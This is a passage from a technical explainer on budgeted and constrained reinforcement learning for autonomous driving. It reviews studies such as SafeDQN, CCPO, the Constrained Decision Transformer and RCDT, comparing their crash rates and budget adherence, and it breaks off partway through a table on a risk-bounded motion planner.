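With mixing allowed, raising the budget from 4 to 5 lets the car overtake readily a little more often and adds 20/9 ≈ 2.22 points of reward. This equals λ, the rate at which reward rises with the budget. λ is 60 below a budget of 1, where the car has to park on some trips, and zero above a budget of 10, where the limit no longer restricts the car.

The policy gains reward at a rate of 2.22 points per trip for each extra crash allowed per million trips. That is 2.22 million points per crash, or the reward from about 37,000 trips spent waiting. A company can use this rate to check its budget. If the rate is very high, a small increase in the budget would make the car much more useful. If it is close to zero, the company could tighten the budget with almost no loss. The rate doesn't measure how much a crash ought to matter, because it depends on the traffic and on the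 points the designer chose for progress.

λ is also easy to misread when the reward already penalizes crashes. SafeDQN's reward subtracts 100 points for a crash, so the total penalty is 100 plus λ.

### When a weight and a budget are equivalent

A policy that scores highest at some fixed weight is also the best policy for a budget equal to its cost, because any policy with more reward and no more cost would have a higher weighted score. At a weight of 3, the example car waits, which is the best it can do with a budget of 1.

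Going from a budget to a weight is harder. Suppose the vehicle in front slows down, so that waiting earns only 51 points, and the other rewards stay the same. The long-gap policy now lies at a corner of the trade-off curve and scores highest at any weight between 2.67 and 4.33. With a budget of 4, λ rises to 3.0 in five updates and stops there because the cost equals the budget. A designer who had fixed the weight at 3 would have got the same policy. With the original rewards, as shown earlier, no weight selects the long-gap policy.

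Even when a matching weight exists, the designer has to solve the problem to find it, and the weight can stop matching when the traffic changes, as in the first overtaking example. Similarly, in merging traffic, a reward designed for one mix of cooperative and uncooperative drivers may not produce the best driving with another. Constrained training can adjust the balance without anyone retuning the reward, but only while training continues. Once the company installs the policy, a change in traffic can push the policy over budget, and λ no longer adjusts to correct this.

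### Results in simulated traffic

Schmidt and colleagues tested SafeDQN on six tasks in SUMO, a traffic simulator, and gave it a limit of one crash per 1,000 drives. They compared it with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, which they trained with a fixed crash penalty. They also compared it with RCPO+, which adds a multiplier to PPO and had a limit of one crash per 100 drives.

| Task | Crashes: PPO | Crashes: RCPO+ | Crashes: SafeDQN | Reward: PPO | Reward: SafeDQN |
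|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 8% | 4% | 0% | 141 | 150 |
| Right turn | 10% | 4% | 0% | 111 | 156 |
| Roundabout | 18% | 6% | 0% | 118 | 44 |
| Highway driving | 20% | 16% | 18% | 144 | 107 |
| Highway merge | 2% | 0% | 0% | 45 | 5 |
| Highway split | 6% | 0% | 0% | 148 | 132 |

SafeDQN had no crashes on five of the tasks, but RCPO+ exceeded its own limit on four. These figures are also flattering, because performance tends to drop late in training with methods of this kind, and Schmidt and colleagues reported the policy with the highest reward among those with the fewest crashes in each run. They tested each policy on 100 drives. Even with all four training runs combined, 400 drives without a crash would be compatible with a crash rate of about 0.7%, seven times the limit.

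The settings also kept the multiplier λ from falling below 99, because it started at 100, changed 1,000 times during training, and dropped by only 0.001 after a batch without crashes. The results are therefore better evidence for a heavy crash penalty with a separate risk estimate than for a search that finds the right multiplier. The heavy penalty may also have contributed to the low rewards at the roundabout and the merge, although Schmidt and colleagues suspect that their set of manoeuvres suited the highway tasks badly.

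Two studies from 2025 suggest that the multiplier by itself adds little. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Leng, Yu and colleagues (2025) simulated turns and crossings at an intersection without signals. An algorithm with a hand-made safety term in its reward collided in 13.7% of runs, and the same algorithm with a multiplier collided in 12.6%. Their method collided in 1.6%. It combines a multiplier with a step that corrects risky manoeuvres and a network that identifies the nearby vehicles that matter most. The collision rate was 4.3% with the network but none of the safety parts, and 7.6% with the safety parts but no network.

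In *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in four city and highway scenarios. Adding a multiplier to a standard algorithm lowered the average collision rate during training from 12% to 10%, and their full method lowered it to 4%. The full method predicts how nearby vehicles will move, then predicts again, assuming drivers respond to the movements it first predicted. It looks further ahead when its predictions are reliable and keeps a wider margin when they aren't. Removing both the repeated prediction and the adjustable look-ahead raised the collision rate on the longest route from 6% to 13.5%.

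Adjusting the multiplier only selects among the policies that training can produce. If the car predicts an oncoming driver's actions poorly, a larger penalty on risk makes it hesitate more often but doesn't improve its predictions. Better prediction shifts the trade-off curve between reward and risk, so the car can get more reward within the same budget.

The limit in the game-theoretic method isn't a crash rate, a drawback it shares with the risk field described earlier. The method limits a risk score to 0.5, where the score is 90% predicted cost and 10% uncertainty, each on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate test with dense traffic and signals, the method drove more efficiently than a simple rule-based car that follows the vehicle ahead, but both collided in 3% of runs.

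### Choosing among human-like manoeuvres

*CIMRL* (Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues, 2024), from the self-driving company Nuro, starts with a model that has learned from recordings of human drivers and proposes several paths the car could take. The method removes every path whose learned risk estimate is above a fixed threshold, and the policy picks the most rewarding of the rest. If no path is below the threshold, a separate recovery policy takes over and tries to reduce the risk. Near the threshold, the method also lowers the estimated reward of risky paths so that the car doesn't switch abruptly between the two policies.

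In Waymax, a simulator built on recorded traffic, the imitation model alone collided in 41.3% of scenes and CIMRL in 16.8%. But reinforcement learning without imitation had a collision rate nearly as low, at 18.0%, and CIMRL left the road more often than the imitation model, in 21.7% of scenes compared with 14.2%.

On Nuro's own scenes, CIMRL scored 82 for collisions and 55 for getting stuck, while the imitation model scored 100 on both. These look like relative scores, though the paper doesn't explain them. Adding paths from hand-written rules lowered the stuck score to 17 but raised the collision score to 88. The other vehicles in these tests followed their recorded movements and couldn't react, which made some collisions unavoidable. Nuro later ran CIMRL policies on public roads, but the paper gives no crash rates for those drives.

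The threshold applies to the predicted risk of each path, so like any per-decision limit, it doesn't replace a budget for the whole trip.

### The case for a better single reward

Abouelazm and colleagues (2025) kept a single reward and improved what it measures. They argue that a penalty at the moment of impact comes too late to teach the car which earlier decisions were dangerous. Their reward therefore subtracts points whenever the car gets closer to something than a minimum distance, which depends on speed and the type of encounter.

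When following another vehicle, for example, the car should be able to stop even if the leader brakes as hard as possible while the car accelerates for 0.3 seconds and then brakes only moderately. With these settings, two vehicles travelling at 6 metres per second should be about 7.4 metres apart. Risk and progress have equal weight, driving style has a quarter of that weight, and comfort has a sixteenth. The penalty for a collision grows with the car's speed. Running out of time carries no penalty, so waiting for a gap doesn't count as failure.

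At simulated intersections without signals, adding the risk term lowered the collision rate from 35.5% to 19.6% in light traffic and from 62.7% to 38.8% in the densest traffic. The paper reports an average reduction of "21%", which matches the drop in percentage points and corresponds to a relative drop of about 40%. This reduction is much larger than the multiplier alone produced in either 2025 study, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

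The gain is smaller when off-road exits are counted as well. The share of drives that ended off the road rose from 0.2% to 7.3% in light traffic and from zero to 12.8% in the densest traffic. Collisions and off-road exits together fell from 35.7% to 26.9% in light traffic and from 62.7% to 51.6% in the densest. The designers still set the weights by hand and didn't compare their reward with a constrained method, so the experiment doesn't show which approach is better.

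A company could combine the two by using the same distances as its cost and letting a multiplier set their weight, though it would still have to convert those distances into an expected number of crashes.

### Crashes during training and budgets too strict to measure

A budget for the finished policy doesn't limit the harm done while the car is learning. On their longest route, Hu and colleagues counted 284 collisions over 2,000 training drives with the game-theoretic method and 454 with an ordinary multiplier. That many collisions would rule out training on a public road. Early training therefore has to happen in simulation, where a collision wastes only computing time, even if the final policy would be safe.

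Very strict budgets are also hard to check. At 4 crashes per million trips, a batch of 10,000 simulated trips has a 96% chance of containing no crash. The program then lowers λ, even though the policy may be exactly at its limit. When a batch contains one crash, the measured rate is 100 per million and λ jumps. SafeDQN's limit of one crash per 1,000 drives was 250 times looser, which made compliance far easier to check. Hu and colleagues say many constrained methods fail to eliminate violations for the same reason, because the policy has less to learn from as crashes become rarer. This is another reason to train on a more frequent stand-in, such as near misses.

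### Budgets that no policy can meet

If every available policy exceeds the budget, λ rises without end. Suppose the company in the example forbids parking and sets a budget of 0.5. Waiting has the lowest remaining cost, 1, so λ grows by 0.05 with every update. The car waits, and eventually the reward hardly affects what it learns. The program gives no warning when this happens, so a company should monitor λ, set a ceiling for it, and treat reaching that ceiling as a sign that the budget or the car has to change.

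A method may also fail to find an acceptable next step even though a good policy exists. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization* (Wen, Duan and colleagues, 2020) builds on a method that allows only small changes to the policy and checks each one against the limit. When no small change meets the limit, the original method ignores reward for one step and only reduces risk. Wen and colleagues object that this slows learning if the policy is fine and the car just started in a dangerous spot. They therefore ran several simulated cars at once and updated the policy only with data from cars for which an acceptable change existed. If there were none, they fell back on reducing risk. However, the policy may then learn least from the situations in which the limit is hardest to keep.

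### Cars that become too cautious

With a strict budget, λ can rise much faster than it falls. In SafeDQN, a batch in which half the drives crash raises λ by 0.499, and undoing that takes 499 batches without a crash. A car that drives badly early on can therefore face an excessive penalty for most of its training, like the car that had a fixed penalty of −5 and never left its starting position.

Researchers can't see this in the collision rate, so they need to count the trips that fail without a crash. Leng and colleagues report a "frozen rate", the share of runs in which the car neither collides nor arrives within 25 seconds. It was 1.7% with the ordinary multiplier and 0.5% with their full method.

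The problem was far more serious in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which used MetaDrive, a simulator that assembles random road maps. Each collision or lane departure counted as a cost of 1. Unconstrained PPO reached its destination on 71% of drives, at an average cost of 15.3. Adding a multiplier cut the cost to 2.6 but lowered the success rate to 63%. With TRPO, a related algorithm, the multiplier cut the cost to 1.6, but the car reached its destination on only 27% of drives.

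### A limit that holds only on average

Using one λ for all driving gives risk the same weight everywhere, so the car can take a large risk in one place and offset it with low risk on quiet roads. Schmidt and colleagues' formal problem requires every manoeuvre in every situation to stay below the limit. SafeDQN can't enforce this because it adjusts its single λ using the average over many drives.

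Hu, Chen and their team added a short-term multiplier to the usual long-term one, which responds to the average cost of a drive. The short-term multiplier responds to a network that predicts whether the car will enter a dangerous state in the next five steps. The team defines dangerous states with rules on speed, time to collision and heading. If the network predicts one, the policy loses reward even when the average cost is within the limit.

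On maps that the car hadn't seen in training, this raised the success rate to 91% and lowered the average cost to 1.3, the best of the nine methods tested. That is still more than one collision or lane departure per drive. At roundabouts and intersections, a competing method had a lower cost. The car trained with this method was more cautious and waited at entrances, where other vehicles that didn't react to it ran into it.

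The short-term multiplier increases the penalty for dangerous states during training, but it doesn't block them once the car is driving. The correction step of Leng and colleagues does act during driving, when a manoeuvre's estimated risk is above the limit. The program adjusts steering and acceleration in up to 50 small steps until the estimate is within the limit, while staying as close as it can to the original choice. If the estimate is still too high after 50 steps, the car carries out the last version anyway.

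## Training one policy for a range of budgets

A company that trained a policy for 4 crashes per million trips and now wants 2 has to set a new β, train again and test the result from scratch. It may want several budgets because a regulator tightens a limit, or because it wants its cars to take less risk at night. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that a car could use one limit on an empty highway and another in a crowded city.

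A single policy can drive at any budget in a range if it is trained with the budget as an input. Training a separate policy for each of ten budgets would also work, but it would take ten times as much training and provide no policy for the budgets in between.

### The budget as an input

In 2016, Craig Boutilier and Tyler Lu introduced the budgeted Markov decision process (BMDP), the mathematical form of this problem. The solution to a BMDP is a single policy that takes β as an input and solves the CMDP for every β in the range.

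According to Carrara and colleagues, Boutilier and Lu's method needs a finite list of situations and the probabilities of moving between them. Nobody has such a list for traffic, where positions and speeds vary continuously. Carrara's team therefore extended the BMDP to continuous situations and found a way to learn the policy from simulated drives.

At every step, their policy receives the situation $s$ and the budget β, and returns a manoeuvre $a$ together with a budget $\beta_a$ for the next step:

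$$(s,\beta)\longmapsto(a,\beta_a)$$

As before, the policy aims first to stay within the budget, then to maximize reward, and then to lower cost. The car needs the second output, $\beta_a$, because it may meet several chances to overtake. If it is allowed to spend 10% of the drive in the oncoming lane, it has to decide how much of that time to use at this gap and how much to save, and $\beta_a$ carries that decision forward to later steps.

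### One decision with numbers

Suppose the car is behind a slow vehicle and its budget lets it spend up to 10% of the drive in the oncoming lane. Each step in that lane uses 2%, and there is no discounting. A neural network estimates the remaining cost and reward for every combination of manoeuvre and next budget. The numbers are invented, and the table shows only six of the combinations.

| Option | Manoeuvre now | Next budget | Expected cost | Expected reward |
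|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stay behind | 0% | 0% | 20 |
| B | Slow down | 0% | 0% | 18 |
| C | Stay behind | 6% | 6% | 23 |
| D | Move left | 8% | 10% | 23.5 |
| E | Move left | 14% | 16% | 26 |
| F | Move left | 28% | 30% | 28 |

The program plots these options with cost on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis, and finds the upper edge of their convex hull. This edge is the line a string would follow if stretched tightly over the top of the points. It passes through A, C, E and F, while B and D lie below it.

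Next, the program finds the two neighbouring points on the edge whose costs $c_1$ and $c_2$ lie on either side of the budget. Here they are C, at 6%, and E, at 16%. It picks the more expensive one with probability

$$p=\frac{\beta-c_1}{c_2-c_1}=\frac{10-6}{16-6}=0.4$$

and the cheaper one otherwise. The expected cost is 0.6 × 6% + 0.4 × 16% = 10%, exactly the budget, and the expected reward is 0.6 × 23 + 0.4 × 26 = 24.2. Option D also costs 10% and needs no random draw, but it earns only 23.5. With a budget above 30%, the car would simply take F.

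After the draw, the car either stays behind with a budget of 6% or moves left with a budget of 14%. So a car set to 10% can have a larger budget one step later. The average is still 10%, since the car uses an average of 0.8% on this step and has an average of 9.2% left for the rest of the drive. But a passenger who chooses 10% has chosen an average over many drives, and on this drive the car might spend 16% of the time in the oncoming lane. The objections to picking a policy at random before each trip also apply here, and the car may make a new draw at every decision.

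The procedure as printed also has a gap. If no two neighbouring options have costs on either side of the budget, it picks the option with the highest reward. That is right when the budget exceeds every cost on the edge, but when the budget is lower than every estimated cost, the car should take the lowest-cost option instead. Carrara and colleagues assume that some policy can always meet the budget, so this second case never arises in their theory. It could arise in practice, because a network rarely estimates a cost as exactly zero, and anyone who builds a car this way should make the lowest-cost option the fallback.

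### Learning the estimates

The training method, Budgeted Fitted-Q, works on a stock of recorded steps from simulated drives. For each step, the program looks at the situation that followed and makes the decision just described, using its current estimates. It then calculates what the two estimates for the recorded step should have been:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{reward target}&=r+\gamma\big[(1-p)\,r_1+p\,r_2\big]\\ \text{cost target}&=c+\gamma\big[(1-p)\,c_1+p\,c_2\big]\end{aligned}$$

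Here $r$ and $c$ are the reward and cost of the recorded step, and $r_1$, $r_2$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ belong to the two options in the mixture. The program adjusts the network to fit these targets and starts again. It did this 15 times on the overtaking task.

A single network produces both estimates for every manoeuvre. The budget is only one number and the traffic description is long, so the network could easily learn to ignore the budget. To prevent this, the designers added a small, separate set of connections that expands the budget before the network combines it with the traffic description.

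The recorded drives have to cover the whole range of budgets. Reinforcement learning programs often explore by starting with random manoeuvres and gradually switching to the most rewarding ones, but this fills the records with bold driving. Carrara's team instead drew a random starting budget for each practice drive, and even the random manoeuvres had to stay within the budget on average.

One experiment compared the usual exploration with random starting budgets in a small maze that had a risky, rewarding corridor and a safe, less rewarding one. With the usual exploration, the program concentrated on the risky corridor, and the resulting policy did badly at low budgets. With random starting budgets, it explored both corridors, and the policy did well across the range of budgets.

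### Why convergence is unproven

In ordinary reinforcement learning with exact calculations, each round of updates shrinks any error in the estimates to at most γ times its previous size. Such an update is a contraction, and repeating it always leads to the same answer. Carrara and colleagues prove that the budgeted update isn't a contraction.

Their counterexample has a cautious option with zero reward and zero cost, and a bold option with a reward of $1/\gamma$ and a cost of 0.001. With a budget of 0.001, the car takes the bold option. If both cost estimates rise by 0.001, the bold option exceeds the budget, so the car takes the cautious one and gets no reward. After one discounted update, the two sets of estimates differ by 1 in reward, a thousand times the original difference in cost. In driving terms, a very small change in how risky a gap looks can decide whether the car overtakes.

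The estimates did settle in the team's experiments. The team conjectures that the update is a contraction when the slope of reward with respect to cost always stays below $1/\gamma-1$. With γ = 0.9, as in the overtaking task, the slope can be up to 0.11. But two of the three tasks used γ = 1, which would require a slope below zero, so the conjecture can't explain why the estimates settled in those tasks. Those tasks last only nine or ten steps, which may be why a dozen rounds of updates were enough. A company that trains a car on long drives has no general guarantee that the estimates will settle, and should check whether they stop changing.

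### The overtaking test

The team ran the driving test on the two-way road described at the start, with a reward for speed and a cost for time in the oncoming lane. Each drive lasted 15 seconds, with two to six other vehicles. The team compared the single policy with ten others, each trained separately with its own fixed weight on cost.

One budgeted policy did almost as well as the ten weighted policies, and its results varied less across repeated training runs. At a budget of 1, the car immediately moved into the oncoming lane and drove as fast as it could, dodging traffic. At 0.2, it sometimes overtook but quickly returned to its own lane.

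The policy kept to low budgets less accurately. With a budget of 0, the car should never have entered the oncoming lane, yet its average cost was about 0.1, meaning it was in that lane about 10% of the time. Carrara and colleagues suggest this happened because the program learned from the one outcome recorded after each step instead of averaging over all possible outcomes, and because the network only approximates the true values. The method kept to its budgets well in a separate test on a phone system for booking restaurants, where the cost was the chance that a caller hung up when the system asked for keypad entries.

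Discounting makes it harder to tell from the cost what share of the time the car spends in the oncoming lane. If the car decides once a second, 15 seconds in that lane add up to a discounted cost of only about 0.53, so any budget above that places no limit on driving there. If the reported 0.1 is a discounted figure, the car spent more than 10% of the time in the oncoming lane.

The miss also reduces the method's practical advantage. A designer with ten weighted policies has to drive each one to measure its cost before choosing one for a budget of 0.2. The budgeted policy was meant to avoid this step, but its real cost can be 0.1 above the setting, so the designer still has to measure it.

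The experiment limited time in the oncoming lane, not crashes. As the paper defines them, neither score includes a term for hitting an oncoming car. A car that overtakes slowly on an empty road uses more of this budget than one that squeezes through a gap in two seconds. If the budget limited the chance of a crash instead, an error of 0.1 would add 100,000 crashes per million trips. The test shows that one network can learn a range of trade-offs, but it gives little evidence about whether a network could tell a budget of 4 crashes per million trips from a budget of 2.

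### Filling in limits that nobody trained

Budgeted Fitted-Q practised with budgets from the whole range. Yao and colleagues wanted to practise with only a few limits and have the policy work at the others. Their method, Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization (CCPO), starts by training several policies, each with its own limit, and pooling what they experience. It then splits each estimate into one part that depends on the situation and the action, and another that depends only on the limit:

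$$Q(s,a\mid\beta)=\psi(s,a)^{\top}z(\beta)$$

Both parts are lists of numbers, and the program multiplies them pairwise and adds up the products. If $z$ changes smoothly with β, the program can estimate the values for a limit of 30 from what it learned at limits of 20 and 40.

The program then works out, for each limit, how likely the ideal policy would be to take each action:

$$q(a\mid s,\beta)\;\propto\;\pi(a\mid s,\beta)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_r-\lambda_\beta Q_c}{\eta_\beta}\right)$$

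Actions with a high reward and a low cost become more likely than they were under the current policy π. The multiplier $\lambda_\beta$ has a separate value for each limit, and $\eta_\beta$ controls how far the policy may move in one update. The program then trains one network to imitate these ideal choices at all the limits. This resembles repeating the multiplier method for every limit, except that the program calculates each $\lambda_\beta$ from its estimates, without new practice drives for every limit.

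Yao and colleagues trained with cost limits of 20, 40 and 60 and tested from 10 to 70 in steps of 5. Simulated robots had to run or circle quickly without leaving a safe area, and the running robots also had to stay within a speed limit. They compared CCPO with two simpler methods. One adds the cost limit to the policy's inputs and otherwise trains as usual. The other blends the outputs of the two policies trained at the nearest limits. The table gives the average cost above the limit, at limits not used in training.

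| Task | CCPO | Limit as an extra input | Blend of two policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circling | 0.83 | 6.29 | 5.59 |
| Car, circling | 1.49 | 12.74 | 9.14 |
| Drone, circling | 0.47 | 14.97 | 7.23 |
| Drone, running | 0.33 | 9.96 | 60.39 |
| Ant-like robot, running | 3.25 | 7.76 | 0.03 |

(The second column uses an algorithm called SAC and the third one called TRPO. Yao and colleagues also tried a second algorithm for each idea.)

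CCPO came close to most limits but didn't keep strictly within them. On the last task, the simple blend was much safer but earned about 8% less reward. On the drones, blending did badly, even with twice as many trained limits. Blending would also be a poor choice for overtaking, because the car could end up on the centre line, halfway between staying in lane and moving left. The mixture in Budgeted Fitted-Q avoids this by choosing one manoeuvre or the other.

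Yao and colleagues also prove a bound on the excess cost, and the bound tightens as the number of trained limits grows. The proof assumes that the split into two parts is accurate and the trained limits are evenly spaced, and it covers only limits inside the range. The car in these tests drove in circles, so CCPO's accuracy in traffic is unknown.

### Copying recorded drives at a requested cost

Both methods so far learn by trial and error, so they crash in simulation as they learn. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method that learns only from recordings. The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) uses the same kind of neural network as language models, but its input is a sequence of situations and actions instead of words, along with the reward and the cost still to come at each point in the recording.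 It learns to predict the next recorded action.

To use the trained model, someone requests a total reward and a total cost, such as a reward of 80 and a cost of 10. The model produces the action that would typically have come next in a recording with those totals. After each step, the program subtracts the actual reward and cost from the request. Once the car has incurred a cost of 8, for example, the requested cost for the rest of the drive is 2. Budgeted Fitted-Q doesn't keep a running balance like this.

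A request can be impossible to meet because no recorded run earned that much reward at so low a cost. The model then has to miss one of its two targets, and it might exceed the cost limit. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues copy the most rewarding run within the limit, relabel the copy with the requested reward and cost, and add it to the training data. This teaches the model to respond to impossible requests with the best safe run it has seen.

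On five robot tasks with a cost limit of 10, the model used 72% of the limit on average and earned a reward of 83, on a scale where 100 is the best run in the data. Training without the relabelled runs raised its cost to 154% of the limit, and an older version of the network that only received the cost as an extra input reached 442%. Copying only the safe recordings kept the cost at 39% of the limit but earned a reward of 71.

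The actual cost followed the requested cost and stayed below it, but levelled off when the request exceeded the highest cost in the recordings. This failure is reassuring compared with that of a simpler imitation model, which either far exceeded the requested cost or lost reward when given the same requests. These tasks didn't include traffic either.

The method judges a drive by how it turned out, which is a serious weakness when the cost is crashes. The policy of overtaking readily crashes 10 times per million trips, so if the company records a million of its drives, 999,990 of them end with a cost of zero and a reward of 80. A model asked for high reward and no crashes would learn to drive this way. Liu and colleagues filter out unusual lucky runs, but here nearly all the runs are lucky. The company also can't request a cost of 0.000004, because each recorded trip has either no crash or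 one. The method suits costs that build up during every drive, such as seconds in the oncoming lane, or a predicted risk that counts even when no crash occurs.

### A driving test with recorded data

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ask when such a model will deliver the cost that someone requests. In their analysis, the error is at most proportional to

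$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, ε is the chance that a step turns out differently from what the situation and action would normally produce, and α is the share of recorded drives with exactly the requested reward and cost. If one drive in ten matches the request, the bracket equals 12. If one in a thousand does, it equals 1,002, and the guarantee is more than 80 times weaker. Fast drives at low cost are what a company wants to request and may be the rarest in its recordings. Traffic is also unpredictable, which makes ε large.

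The inequality for cost, as printed, bounds only how far the actual cost can fall below the requested cost. Bai and colleagues describe it as a bound on the mismatch, but a regulator setting a safety limit would need the opposite inequality, which bounds how far the actual cost can exceed the request.

The Return-Cost Regularized Constrained Decision Transformer (RCDT) makes three changes to training. It gives more weight to recorded drives with high reward and low cost. It pushes the model towards actions with a higher estimated reward, so the model can do better than the drives it copies. It also adds a penalty on estimated cost. Like the multiplier λ, this penalty rises when the estimated cost is above a reference level and falls when it is below, and the reference level is fixed for each set of recordings. The requested cost is still an input, so one trained model can run at several cost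 limits.

They tested it on 34 tasks, nine of which used recorded driving from the MetaDrive simulator. These nine differed in road layout and amount of traffic. Costs in the driving tasks came from events such as collisions and leaving the road, and the cost limits were 10, 20 and 40 per drive. The table shows averages over the nine driving tasks and the three limits. A reward of 1 equals that of the best recorded drive, and a cost of 1 equals the limit.

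| Method | Reward | Cost | One model for all limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy all recorded drives | 0.42 | 2.06 | Yes |
| Copy only safe drives | 0.18 | 0.58 | Yes |
| CDT | 0.40 | 0.95 | Yes |
| RCDT | 0.69 | 0.71 | Yes |
| TraC, which imitates drives classed as desirable | 0.53 | 0.54 | No |
| FISOR, which stays where the data look safe | 0.36 | 0.08 | No |

RCDT earned the most reward of these six methods, and its average cost was below the limit on all nine driving tasks. CDT exceeded the limit on two of those tasks, and on one its cost was 2.5 times the limit. RCDT exceeded the limit on five of the other 25 tasks. A single RCDT model beat methods trained separately for each limit, which is good evidence that making the limit adjustable needn't reduce performance.

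The averages are weaker evidence that the setting works. A car that ignored the requested limit and always had a cost of 12 would score 1.2 at a limit of 10, 0.6 at 20 and 0.3 at 40. Its average would be 0.7, almost the same as RCDT's 0.71. The average therefore doesn't show whether a car follows its setting, so a buyer would want to see the cost at each limit.

The limits are also very loose. If each collision or road departure counts as 1 point, as in the MetaDrive study with two multipliers, the strictest limit allows ten of them in a single drive.

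### Caution that adapts to uncertainty

A car's caution can also be made adjustable without a budget. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the network estimates the average score that each manoeuvre will lead to. In distributional reinforcement learning, it estimates the whole spread of possible scores, and the car can then give the bad ones more or less weight when choosing a manoeuvre. *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving* (Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues, 2021) applied this to crossing and merging at simulated intersections where parked cars or buildings might hide other traffic.

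The car ranks manoeuvres by conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average score in the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and a smaller α makes the car more cautious. The network trains with many values of α, so α can change during a drive.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that waiting always scores 0.7. Going now scores 0.9, except for a 5% chance of a dangerous approach, which scores −1. On average, going scores 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 ≈ 0.81, so at α = 1 the car goes. At α = 0.2, only the worst 20% of outcomes are averaged, and a quarter of those are dangerous approaches. Going then scores 0.25 × (−1) + 0.75 × 0.9 ≈ 0.43, so the car waits. If the car has a clear view and the chance of a dangerous approach is only 1%, going scores about 0.81 even at α = 0.2, so the car goes.

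The method is attractive because a car that learned one fixed level of caution may be too cautious in clear conditions or not cautious enough when a parked van blocks the view. But the risk that a given α tolerates depends on how much there is to gain, as it does with a reward weight, so α isn't a limit on risk. In the example, a setting of 0.2 tolerates a 2.1% chance of a dangerous approach. If the score for waiting drops to 0.5, the same setting tolerates 4.2%.

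Kamran and colleagues use a separate check, which doesn't depend on α, to prevent collisions. Before each manoeuvre, the program assumes that a hidden car is approaching at top speed from just out of sight, that visible cars on the crossing road are speeding up, and that the car in front is braking to a stop. The manoeuvre passes only if the self-driving car could still stop before the crossing point or clear it in time afterwards. Otherwise, an emergency manoeuvre replaces it. In training, the learned policy loses points for each replacement, so it learns to choose manoeuvres that pass the check.

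In simulation, the distributional policy was on average 8 seconds faster than an ordinary learned policy. It needed 83% fewer interventions than a rule-based policy that always took the fastest manoeuvre that passed the check, and was only slightly slower. It still drove reliably when sensor noise was twice as high as in training. Turning up the boldness makes the ride faster and less comfortable, but the check stays equally strict. The protection holds only if real traffic does nothing worse than the check assumes.

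### How a style input differs from a budget

Some recent driving policies take a style setting as an input, such as the collision weight in the self-play study by Sisask and colleagues. These policies are technically close to budgeted ones, since in both a single number changes how the network drives.

Suppose a company uses the four policies for the two-way road and builds a slider for the reward weight, from 0 to 60 points for each crash per million trips. At 2.22, the car switches from overtaking readily to waiting, so the first 4% of the slider gives 10 crashes per million trips and the rest gives 1. A slider for the budget, from 1 to 10 crashes per million trips, changes the crash rate evenly along its whole length, provided that the car may mix policies. If traffic changes, the switch on the first slider moves to a different weight. The numbers on the budget slider still stand for the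 same crash limits, although a trained policy may no longer meet them.

A style input is still useful when nobody needs a particular level of risk, and it can control things that a harm budget leaves out, such as how sharply the car brakes. A budget input works as a budget only if the car keeps to it. The overtaking car spent 10% of its time in the wrong lane at a budget of 0, so its input was in effect a style input. But because the budget was a percentage, the error was visible, as it would not have been with a collision weight.

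## Checking that the car keeps the budget it was given

The designers of the overtaking car discovered its error at a budget of 0 only because they had measured the cost. A company whose car has an adjustable budget has to measure the cost across the whole range of settings, and then work out how far the results hold on the road.

### Measuring the cost at every setting

The company picks the settings to test before it sees any results. It sets aside scenarios that the training program never used and runs the car through the same ones at each setting, so that differences come from the setting rather than the traffic. It adds up the safety cost over each complete drive, calculates a confidence interval for the average at each setting, and plots the measured cost against the budget. It also plots the reward, because a parked car would stay within the budget.

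Measured cost should rise with the setting, and the upper end of each interval should stay below the limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company simulates a difficult left turn 20,000 times at each of five limits on the share of runs with a collision:

| Limit | Measured | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.40% | 0.32–0.50% |
| 0.5% | 0.38% | 0.30–0.48% |
| 1% | 0.85% | 0.73–0.99% |
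| 2% | 2.60% | 2.4–2.8% |
| 4% | 2.68% | 2.5–2.9% |

The car collides in about 0.4% of runs at both of the two lowest settings, and the policy can't get below this rate. Either the traffic makes some collisions unavoidable, or the policy's estimates of collision risk are too coarse to tell a small risk from none. To find out, the company can train a second policy only to avoid collisions and run it on the same scenarios. If that policy also collides in 0.4% of runs, the company needs better sensors, better manoeuvres or an easier route. If it collides less often, the adjustable policy needs more training at low budgets.

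When given a risk budget of 2%, the car exceeds it. The test traffic may differ from the training traffic, or the policy may have had too little training with budgets near 2%. The method also contributes, because the policy chooses the most rewarding manoeuvre whose estimated risk fits the budget, and so tends to choose manoeuvres whose risk it has underestimated. Its estimates can be right on average over all manoeuvres and still be too low for the ones it chooses.

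The curve is flat between 2% and 4%. It may be flat because the car already drives as boldly as is useful, which is harmless. But it may also be flat because the network ignores its budget input, or because the recordings include no drives at the requested limit. A flat stretch is more suspicious in the middle of the range than at the top.

As with RCDT, averaging over the settings would hide these faults, because the average measured rate is 1.38%, below the average limit of 1.52%.

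### A planner with an explicit risk bound

Few researchers have published such a sweep for driving. Huang, Hong and colleagues came close in *Online Risk-Bounded Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments* (2019), with a planner that calculates the risk of each plan. In the CARLA simulator, their car waits to turn left as another car approaches. The other car may keep going or slow down to let it turn. The planner compares the other car's recent path with recorded examples of both manoeuvres and updates the probability of each. It then searches for the quickest plan whose chance of a near collision stays below a bound, Δ.

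They ran each planner 1,000 times, and did the same for a lane change among three slower cars. The times are averages over the runs without a collision.

| Planner | Left turn: no collision | Time | Lane change: no collision | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
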